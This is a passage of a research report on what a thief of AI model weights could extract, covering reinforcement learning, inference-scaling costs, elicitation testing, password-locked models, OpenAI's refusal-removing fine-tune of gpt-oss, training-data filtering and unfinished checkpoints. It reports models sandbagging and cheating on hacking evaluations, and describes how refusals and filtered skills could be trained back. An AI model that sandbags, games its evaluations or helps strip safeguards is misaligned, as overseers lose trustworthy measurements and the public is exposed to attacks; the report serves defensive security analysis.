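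The experiments on agents so far point in this direction. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, extended pass@k to count both the number of attempts and the number of rounds of tool use in each. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model a search tool and questions that needed successive searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts of up to five rounds, the untrained model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the trained one 81. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do. But the trained model gained five questions and lost one, and if training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in five.

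*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from four kinds of interactive task, including multi-turn programming and database queries. The trained agents stayed ahead of the base model as the number of attempts grew. With fewer turns allowed per attempt, their lead shrank, and on some tasks the base model overtook the trained agent.

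To find out why, the researchers put a base model and its trained version in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose better in only 46.8% of situations in the programming task and 42.8% in a puzzle about crossing a grid. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, the figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The trained model also completed 38.5% of the programming tasks after an inserted mistake, compared with 22.9% for the base model. Training had mainly taught the agents to recover from errors, which helps only if they have enough turns left.

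The trained agent's individual actions were almost as probable under the base model as the base model's own. However, whole successful runs were about 10^99 times as probable under the trained model as under the base model. This ratio exaggerates the difference in ability, because it is based on the exact wording of each run and the base model might succeed with different wording. Still, it shows how small changes at each step add up to runs that the base model would almost never produce.

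*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning helps create abilities when search, interaction or new information changes the attempts a model makes. Agent tasks provide all three. But Zhu and colleagues did their single-step analysis only on a model with 4 billion parameters, and the largest models in any of these comparisons have 32 billion, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to the leading companies' models.

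### When a rare success is useful to a thief

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities, a stolen base model can already do much of what the finished model can, given many attempts. But the thief also has to recognise the right answer. Suppose the base model solves a task once in 250 tries. If a program can check an answer in a second, finding a right one takes about four minutes of checking on average. If an expert needs ten minutes per answer, it takes about 42 hours, and if each answer requires a laboratory experiment, the rare success is practically worthless. A majority vote would not help, because the right answer is almost never the most common one.

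Long jobs also become easier when the work is easy to check. With the base model that gets each step right 80% of the time, a thief who could check each of the 100 steps and retry only the failures would need about 125 steps, instead of five billion complete runs. This is rarely possible in real jobs, because some mistakes become visible only much later.

The same check can serve as the reward for reinforcement learning. A thief who can use rare successes, as in building software exploits, can therefore also try to train the base model to succeed more often. In such fields the base model deserves almost as much protection as the finished model. Where checking is slow and expensive, the finished weights are worth much more than the base weights, because they reflect expert grading that a thief could not easily repeat.

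If reinforcement learning creates abilities, as it may on long agent tasks, a thief needs that training as well as the base model. Even then, a base model that never succeeds today could become dangerous. Qu's models needed only modest extra training before reinforcement learning began to work. Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger model, unlike reinforcement learning, raised the whole pass@k curve well above the base model's. A thief might therefore get the first successes by fine-tuning the stolen weights on the outputs of a model that is already available.

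## How much more can the same weights do with more run-time compute?

Asking a base model the same question hundreds of times takes computing power, so what a thief can get from stolen weights depends partly on how much compute the thief has. This is also true of post-trained models. The same weights can fail at a task with little compute but succeed with much more.

### Longer reasoning, more attempts, more agents

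To produce one token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations for each weight it uses. The compute needed for an answer therefore depends mainly on how many tokens the model writes to reach it.

A user can let the model reason for longer. The model predicts each token from the text so far, including its own reasoning, so it can build on intermediate results, detect a contradiction and start again. A user can also have the model make many separate attempts and pick the best, or run many agents at once, each working on part of the job and sharing what it finds. Sharing lets agents avoid dead ends that others have already found, which separate attempts might repeat. The agents also finish sooner, which matters to an attacker who wants to exploit a flaw before somebody fixes it.

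The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) states that extra computation before a model's final answer has brought particularly large gains on complex reasoning in mathematics, software engineering and science.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

As with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is P = 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Turned round, the formula gives the number of attempts needed for a chosen chance of success:

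k = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

These figures imply that someone with enough money could do almost anything, but real attempts do much worse. In the best-known experiment, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (*Large Language Monkeys*, 2024) had an open-weight DeepSeek model try to fix real software bugs. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250, which beat the best single-attempt result of the time, 43%. If every bug had had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, five attempts would have fixed 58%.

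The formula fails here because bugs differ. The model fixes some in the first few tries, but others depend on something it consistently gets wrong, so attempt 200 fails for the same reason as attempt 2. When the kind of bug is unknown, each failure is a sign that the next attempt will probably fail too. In an attack on a live system, the attempts also affect each other, because a failed one can alert the defenders.

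Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved often rises by a similar amount each time the number of attempts is multiplied by ten. They modelled it with an exponentiated power law, which can be written as

share solved = e^(−a / k^b)

The two bug-fixing results give a = 1.84 and b = 0.21. Extending that curve gives a success rate of about 65% at 1,000 attempts and 76% at 10,000. Two points aren't enough to test the curve, but if it holds, the last 11 percentage points would take nine times as many attempts as the first 65.

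These results count a problem as solved if any of the attempts is right. Brown and colleagues note that when software can check the answers, as it can for programs and formal proofs, more right answers among the attempts translate directly into better performance. But with an imperfect checker, extra attempts also produce more wrong answers that get accepted. Suppose a model is right once in 1,000 attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. After 10,000 attempts it will have accepted about 10 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Another 10,000 attempts would double both numbers, so still only one accepted answer in eleven would be right. For this reason, a commenter on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an essay from January 2025, expected much smaller gains in other fields than in mathematics and code.

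### Exchanging training compute for run-time compute

In *Trading off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI made an early estimate of how much run-time compute it takes to replace training compute. They compared five techniques, including repeated attempts, step-by-step reasoning and tree search, in which a program explores branching sequences of moves. Typically, a developer could use a tenth of the training compute and get the same performance by using somewhat more than ten times as much compute at run time. Combining techniques might reduce training compute by a factor of 100 or 1,000, but they expected little further gain from combining more than two.

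They made an exception for tasks where answers are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm. For these, a million times more run-time compute could make up for 1,000 times less training compute. They thought few economically important tasks would qualify, but named hacking as one that might. They also noted that a company with millions of users has good reason to keep each answer cheap. There may therefore be more capable versions of its models that it cannot afford to offer at scale, but that a user with only a few questions could afford to run.

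Their evidence predates reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, repeated the estimate with recent ones. On a set of difficult science questions, the best models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while those trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that making up for a tenfold reduction in training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more run-time compute, or about 25 times as much, although these two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Either number agrees with the older estimate. The extra compute required may be lower still, since models trained with less compute are often smaller and so use less compute per token.

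Scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every half-year of data that Ruiloba Portilla examined, and the longest runs were usually not the best ones. On most tests the levelling-off point rose over time, so newer models can benefit from more tokens.

That is less of a ceiling than it looks, because the curves combine different models at different budgets, and a weak model that produces long outputs lowers the average at the high-budget end. The curves also come mostly from tests with short answers, where more reasoning doesn't help a model that has already worked out the answer. A comparison of two OpenAI open-weight models, each run at three levels of effort, gives cleaner evidence for a fixed set of weights. Both usually improved with more tokens. The larger one, which took nine times as much compute to train, gained about five times as much per extra token on scientific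 programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of tool use. The larger model's advantage per extra token tended to be greater on harder tests. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the smaller model can solve the easier problems, so it can score well on them without much extra run-time compute.

More run-time compute can make up for a training shortfall of perhaps one or two orders of magnitude, and for much more only where software can check the result.

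### Breaking into a simulated company

Hacking a network is a long job of many dependent steps. The British government's AI Security Institute tested AI models on such a job, using a simulated company network it had built with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports the results, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the time and cost of the break-ins.

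| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had spent five months on the network and expected it to hold much longer. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

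Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists reasons for caution about its results. No security team was watching the network, a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, and OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. The first two made the test easier than a real attack. Because the safeguards were off, the results don't apply to the public version of the model, but they are a better guide to what a thief could do.

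These runs show how small the necessary budget has become. The institute didn't vary the budget, so the runs cannot show how the chance of success grows with spending. If a model succeeds nearly every time, a thief would gain little from repeated attempts except speed. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, so a thief in a hurry could start several runs and use whichever finished first.

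They also show that better weights save run-time compute. GPT-6.2 Astra did the same job as its predecessor for 61% less.

### HAWK and Navier–Stokes

Two results from 2026 suggest what much larger budgets can do. The first concerns HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Experts had been reviewing it for two years. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

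That is roughly $1,700 an hour, or 150 times what GPT-6.2 Astra cost per hour in the simulated network. Some of the difference may come from a higher price per token, but the rate suggests many copies working in parallel. A criminal group could raise $100,000, and an intelligence service could easily afford it. But one success at one budget doesn't show what the model would have found for $10,000, or whether a weaker model could have found the same attack for $1 million. The researcher's contribution is also hard to separate from the model's.

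OpenAI went further in September, when it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and carries a million-dollar prize. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work by one agent. At the hourly cost of GPT-6.2 Astra in the simulated network, the work would have cost nearly $10 million.

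The result shows that 10,000 copies of a model can work on a single problem without the effort breaking down into duplication or confusion. A computer could check the finished proof, which makes mathematics unusually suitable for using this much compute. But without a 100-agent run for comparison, nobody can tell how much the other 9,900 agents contributed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started with a promising direction that a thief's agents might have had to find for themselves.

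### How much computing power could a thief get?

To run a model at a useful speed, a thief needs enough fast memory to hold all its weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion weights, according to NVIDIA. They fill 800 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, a common compressed form. An H200, a widely used NVIDIA chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights fit on a single server with eight of these chips, with room left for the text the model is working on. Renting that server costs about $210,000 a year, assuming $3 per chip per hour.

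Thousands of agents can share a smaller number of servers, because the chips can load each part of the model once and use it to calculate the next token for many agents together. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve at once while maintaining a required speed. For V4 Pro, NVIDIA gives required speeds of 20 and 60 tokens per second for each agent. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 1.4 agents per chip on the H200 and 57.5 on the newer GB300, which works in racks of 72 chips.

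The leading private models need more hardware than V4 Pro. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how much work the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could do. If the chips all ran V4 Pro, they could supply as many working hours as 8 billion full-time employees. If they ran today's most capable models, they could supply only as many as 140 to 700 million employees. An agent based on a top model therefore needs 11 to 57 times as much hardware as one based on V4 Pro. The table's last row uses this ratio.

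| What the thief runs | H200 chips | GB300 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One copy of V4 Pro | 8 (one server) | 3 or 4 |
| 10,000 agents using V4 Pro | about 7,100 | about 170 |
| 10,000 agents using a top private model | – | about 2,000 to 10,000 |

Running 10,000 agents on a stolen top model for 88 hours would cost a thief $1 million to $5 million, assuming a price of $6 per GB300 per hour. This rough estimate takes NVIDIA's results at face value, and a thief without the developer's serving software would get less out of each chip. Still, an error of a factor of three either way would not change who could afford the run. A small criminal group could run a handful of agents all year, but an effort on the scale of Navier–Stokes needs a wealthy company or a state.

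States have the chips they would need. About 10% of the world's AI computing power has gone to China since 2022, compared with 72% to the United States (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Some of China's share arrives illegally. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, that would be 60,000 chips, several times the number needed for the last row of the table.

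Chinese companies have also rented computing power in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). This should hinder a company that needs tens of thousands of chips for months, but it will probably do much less to stop an intelligence service that wants a few thousand for a week and can use chips already in its own country.

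Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips explain most of the difference, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. This growth doesn't necessarily leave spare capacity for a thief who rents chips and has to compete with everyone else for them, because demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply (Sevilla, 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*).

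### Does the cost of running a model protect its weights?

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that greater use of run-time compute makes stealing weights less valuable, up to a point. He imagines that training stalls at about the level of GPT-5 while developers use 100 times as much run-time compute. A thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for every answer. In a simple example with invented numbers, a company spends $1 billion on training a model and $1 billion on running it, so a thief running it on the same scale saves half the total. If the running cost rises to $100 billion, the thief saves about 1%.

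*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* applied similar reasoning to terrorists and rival states. OpenAI's o3 then cost around $3,000 per task at its highest setting, so a terrorist group with stolen weights would struggle to get much out of them. Between two states with the same weights, the one with more chips would win. The essay also noted that if run-time compute replaces size, the best models will be smaller files, which are harder to protect by limiting how much data can leave a building.

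Ord first argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that such a shift would lower the importance of securing weights, then softened this to "somewhat lower" in a later version. Ord also makes an exception for thieves who need the model for only a few tasks, such as getting information needed for chemical or biological weapons. They don't have to run the model at scale, and more run-time compute brings more models up to the level they need.

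The exception covers many of the uses that make theft dangerous. Breaking into a network for $168 or weakening a signature scheme for $100,000 is a small job by the standards of a company with millions of users. An attacker might consider either worthwhile even at 100 times the price.

The argument also depends on measuring the value of stolen weights by the money they save. That makes sense for a thief who could otherwise buy access or train a similar model, but many thieves can do neither. Only a small group could buy access to Mythos Preview, and a company that sells access to a model can cut off a customer who uses it for attacks.

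Training is also still improving models. The losses of OpenAI's base models have been falling steeply since early 2026, and in the examples above, better weights lowered the cost of the work. Models with ten times the training compute needed a fourteenth of the tokens to reach the same score. When running costs make up most of the total cost, weights that reduce them become more attractive to steal.

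Costs also keep falling after the theft. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $100,000 today would cost about $600 in two years.

A thief would get only part of that fall in cost, because much of it comes from new models that need fewer tokens, or cheaper ones, for the same result. A thief with old weights benefits only from better chips and better software for running them. Those gains are still substantial. NVIDIA says its GB300 systems produce tokens for as little as a tenth of what they cost on the H200, though that is its own best case. If the cost of running a fixed set of weights fell threefold a year, a budget that buys 100 attempts at the time of the theft would buy 900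 two years later. For a problem the model solves once in a thousand tries, the chance of at least one success would rise from 10% to 59%, assuming independent attempts and no improvement in the thief's methods.

A thief could also reduce the need for long searches by running the stolen model at length on many checkable problems, then training it on the successful answers. The model would then reach similar answers with much less searching. Ord and Ruiloba Portilla both describe developers using run-time compute this way to produce training data. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe whether any company has used each improved model to produce the training data for the next, but found that the cost of the necessary computation is falling fast.

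## Can a developer's tests find what a thief could later bring out?

By October, Alder's developer can test the finished model instead of relying on forecasts. If Alder breaks into a practice network, the test shows that its weights have that capability. A failure shows only that Alder couldn't do it with the prompt, scaffold and budget the developer used, and a thief could use others. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what a thief could get Alder to do, whereas the developer would much rather have an upper bound when choosing a security level.

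### Why scores fall short

A score can be too low because the testers put in too little effort. They may have written a clumsy prompt or stopped the model too early. The model may also have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Or the method needed to bring out the ability may not exist yet.

Suppose the developer tests Alder at date *r*, and a thief who steals it at date *s* can use it for a period *L*. As before, *M* is the measured capability and *E*(*t*) the capability that can be elicited at date *t*. The test then falls short of what the thief could eventually reach by

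E(s + L) − M = [E(r) − M] + [E(s + L) − E(r)]

Weak effort and sandbagging make up E(r) − M, which the developer can reduce by testing harder. The rest comes from later methods and cheaper computing power, and no test at date *r* can reduce it. For example, DeepSeek published the recipe for R1-Zero a month after it released V3's base model, so outside testers could not have used it when V3 came out.

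Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* estimates what people could get out of an unchanging deployment by comparing the testers' labour and skills with those of later users. If the testers worked harder and more skilfully than later users will, the users should not find much more than the testers did. This reasoning is much weaker for stolen weights, because the thief can retrain them and has no deadline.

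A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the successes are genuine. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that copies an answer it found or memorised has not shown that it can do the task. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, testers should look for specific evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim quotations from known solutions, before they discard a high score.

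### Hiding an ability on purpose

Testers normally can't tell how much ability they have missed, because nobody knows the most a model can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, using the score with the password as the measure of how much there was to recover.

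They did this for programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and criticism of faulty code, using models with about 7 billion parameters. How much they recovered depended on what was available for training.

| Available to the tester | What training recovered |
| --- | --- |
| Good worked answers | Most of the hidden ability, often from a single example. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. |
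| Answers from a mediocre model | More than the mediocre model's own ability but less than the hidden ability, however many examples there were |
| Only a way to grade answers | Most of the ability in programming and code criticism, but much less in mathematics |

In mathematics, the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution, so reinforcement learning had few correct solutions to reward. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password. Greenblatt and colleagues also tested very small models with the lock built in from the start of training instead of added afterwards. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples, though the number was still small.

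These results are encouraging for testers who have good examples to train on, but less so for a developer whose model is better than anyone who could write the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that their result with mediocre answers weakens the conclusions from such tests. With the strongest current models, a developer may have to rely on grading the model's answers, which works only if the model sometimes succeeds, and a model that sandbagged perfectly never would.

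A password is also a simpler mechanism than whatever might make a real model underperform, so real hidden abilities may be harder to bring out. The experiment covers only abilities that the right prompt could bring out, so it doesn't measure what tools or long training runs would add. Still, a thief wouldn't need to know that a stolen model was sandbagging, because training it on good examples of the work the thief wanted would probably undo the sandbagging.

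### Telling a latent ability from a missing one

Two models can get the same poor score although one has the ability and the other lacks it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to tell them apart by how much information they absorb as they improve. Before the model trains on each example, the researcher records its loss on the correct answer, in bits. After training, the researcher measures the average loss on new examples. The excess description length is

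EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* just before the model trained on it, and *L* is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Two hypothetical models start training by guessing on questions with four options, which gives a loss of 2 bits per question. Both end at 0.2 bits, meaning they give the right answer a probability of 87%. The first model guesses for ten questions and then drops straight to 0.2 bits, so its EDL, the total loss above that final level, is 10 × 1.8 = 18 bits. The second improves steadily over 10,000 questions and averages 0.9 bits above the final level, so its EDL is 9,000 bits. Training brought out an ability the first model already had, but it had to teach that ability to the second.

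*Bits That Count* (2026) applies this measure to several families of models and finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large part of a model's best performance. The tasks included arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning.

The necessary change to the weights can also be tiny. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At two bytes each, 10,000 parameters take up 20 kilobytes. Finding the right values still requires running the whole model on suitable examples. Someone with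 the weights could also do more than ordinary fine-tuning, so closing 95% of that gap doesn't mean reaching 95% of the capability that could be elicited.

This suggests a cheap test in which the developer fine-tunes Alder briefly on a dangerous skill and tracks its score. If the score jumped after a few examples, a thief with few resources could probably get the skill too, whereas slow improvement would mean that the thief would have to teach the model the skill, which takes more data. The developer would have to discount any gain from learning the format of the answers, which Donoway and colleagues warn can look like a new ability early in training. The test is also harder to run on long hacking jobs than on questions with short answers.

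### What more effort has brought out

The full capability of a real model is unknown, but experiments show how much better the results get when a tester tries harder. METR (2024) measured this gain partly because thieves might improve stolen weights, and a developer would need a safety margin for that. It ran GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks, from fixing a server to answering science questions with a web browser.

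| Version of GPT-4 | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Base model in a simple scaffold | 5% |
| June 2023 release in the same scaffold | 30% |
| June 2023 release with METR's improvements | 38% |

METR's improvements included better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at every step. Together they added 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. OpenAI's post-training had added about three times as much. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to work as an agent.

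However, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and thought that full access to the weights, which a thief would have, might produce substantially better results. METR had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so some of the gap between 5% and 30% may reflect that limited effort.

More recent tests of scaffolds support METR's conclusion. METR found no clear benefit from Claude Code or Codex in the comparison described earlier, or in smaller trials with several other models. Tests with larger token budgets have found much larger gains. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Older models had mostly got stuck early, so a bigger budget rarely changed their results. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks could be solved only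 after it raised the limit from 10 to 50 million tokens. A run with the higher limit cost about $10 on average, which a thief could easily afford.

AISI later estimated the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The length was roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because the tokens a model needs rise almost in proportion to the time a person would need. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. A developer that gives Alder too few tokens could therefore wrongly conclude that it can't do a week's work.

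This error grows as models improve. AISI found that the length of tasks models could complete rose about 60% faster across the past year's releases when it allowed 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. But on a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit.

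AISI advises testers to plot the score against the token budget and to treat the score as a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test ends. A flat curve shows only that more tokens would not raise the score with these weights and this scaffold, and a thief who trained the weights further would get a different curve.

Since testers can't try everything, METR's guidelines describe a way to estimate what moderate extra effort would achieve. Testers sort the model's failures by how easy they would be to fix. If the model refuses, gets the format wrong or gives up with most of its budget left, they fix the problem or count the attempt as a success. If it reasons wrongly about a difficult technical point, and they have seriously tried to fix such mistakes on practice tasks, they count it as a failure. METR calls these recommendations reasoned guesses. AISI's *A structured protocol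 for elicitation experiments* adds that attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power, so testers can vary their effort to match.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

The closest public test of what a skilled thief could do comes from OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, the researchers trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and to stop refusing. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. In one respect this attacker was stronger than most real ones, because the researchers used OpenAI's own best training methods.

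In biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss, after the extra training, with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, which it had rated below its "High" risk threshold. The extra training raised many of gpt-oss's scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it matched o3 on average and beat DeepSeek's model by 3 to 5 points. The three open-weight models had received no such extra training, so the comparison probably overstates how much more dangerous gpt-oss was than they were.

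The extra training improved hacking skill very little. Scores on professional-level practice challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Other ways of bringing out the skill added at most four points. In simulated networks, every model, including o3, failed every time unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be feasible for an attacker searching published code for flaws, but would be conspicuous on a live system.

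OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to release the model. It had an interest in a reassuring answer, but the study openly reports its limits, including small sets of training tasks, simple scaffolds and no additional pre-training. In the hacking tests, the model gave up too early, misjudged time limits and mishandled its tools. METR's guidelines class several such failures as easy to fix, so a tester who followed the guidelines might have reported a higher score. But the failures persisted after a training run by experts, which suggests that they were not easy to fix with the methods of 2025.

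The study is a good template for a new test, but its result is now a poor guide to what the same effort would add to today's weights. Wallace and colleagues attributed the small gain in hacking to the model's weak general skills as an agent. Developers have greatly improved those skills since, as GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins to AISI's simulated company network showed. Open models have advanced too. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are about as good at hacking as the leading private models released four to seven months before them.

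### Leaving hacking out of the training data

A developer can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data to try to limit what others could bring out of it. Moonshot, a Chinese company, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that it announced in October 2026 amid fears that increasingly autonomous AI could make hacking much more common (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

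The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of its improvement over its predecessor. Much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from general skill at programming and long tasks, which Moonshot had strong reasons to keep.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether further fine-tuning restores the lost 9.5 points. The nearest evidence is from OpenAI's study, which compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pre-training, but not in o4-mini's. After both models were trained not to refuse requests, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the filtering had not brought easy safety gains, but also that attackers might gain little by putting the biology data back.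 OpenAI removed only part of the data, so the study doesn't show what a more thorough removal would achieve.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lost skill would probably not be hard to restore. A model that already solves 81% of the tasks gives reinforcement learning plenty of successes to build on, and software can check whether an attack on a practice system worked. If the removed material contained knowledge that the model could not work out, reteaching that knowledge would take more data and compute. Moonshot could measure the difficulty by retraining the model in private and recording how many examples it needs to get back to 90.5%. If a few examples are enough, the removal hid the skill from ordinary tests without making it much harder for anyone with the weights to use.

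## What does a thief gain from a base model or unfinished checkpoint?

A thief may be able to reach only one of the hundreds of files from Alder's training. The released model is the most polished, but some earlier files are attractive because they date from before the developer taught Alder to refuse dangerous requests.

### Four files from one training run

Besides the base and released models, the developer has mid-training checkpoints and probably a post-trained version without refusal training, which it made for its own tests.

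| File | What works at once | What the thief has to add | Missing safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-training checkpoint (early May) | Continuing text and code | The rest of mid-training and all post-training | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring of users |
| Base model (end of May) | The same, with better code and mathematics; rare successes on hard problems | All post-training | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring |
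| Post-trained model without refusal training | Nearly everything the released model can do | A scaffold and computing power | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring |
| Released model (October) | Everything except what it refuses to do | A scaffold, computing power, and training to weaken the refusals | Classifiers, monitoring |

Even a checkpoint from well before May can be close to the finished base model in its loss. Under the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a model with 100 billion parameters has a loss of 1.94 after one trillion tokens and 1.91 after two trillion. That difference is about a seventh of the gap between the two-trillion-token model and one with a tenth of its parameters and data. The formula describes completed runs, and a checkpoint from the middle of a run usually does somewhat worse because it hasn't yet had the smaller weight adjustments that developers make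 towards the end.

Small differences in loss still matter to someone who plans to train the model further. Cursor, which sells an AI programming tool, reports a test of this in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Its researchers made three versions of a small open-weight model with different amounts of extra pre-training, mostly on code, then gave each the same reinforcement learning. The lower a version's loss, the more reward it earned after the same number of steps. A thief with a fixed budget for reinforcement learning would therefore get more from the base model than from a checkpoint saved weeks earlier.

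Developers make versions of their models without refusal training because testers can't judge how dangerous a model's answers would be if it refuses to give them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes such a "helpful-only" version, which specialists used to test the model's knowledge of biological and chemical weapons. It came from an earlier point in training than the released model, and Anthropic expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous abilities but did not compare them directly. The helpful-only version still tended to hold back on a small fraction of harmful biology tasks, but a thief who doesn't know how to train models would probably find it the most useful of the four files.

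### The safeguards that stay behind

Classifiers, identity checks and account bans are not part of the weights, so a thief simply doesn't run them.

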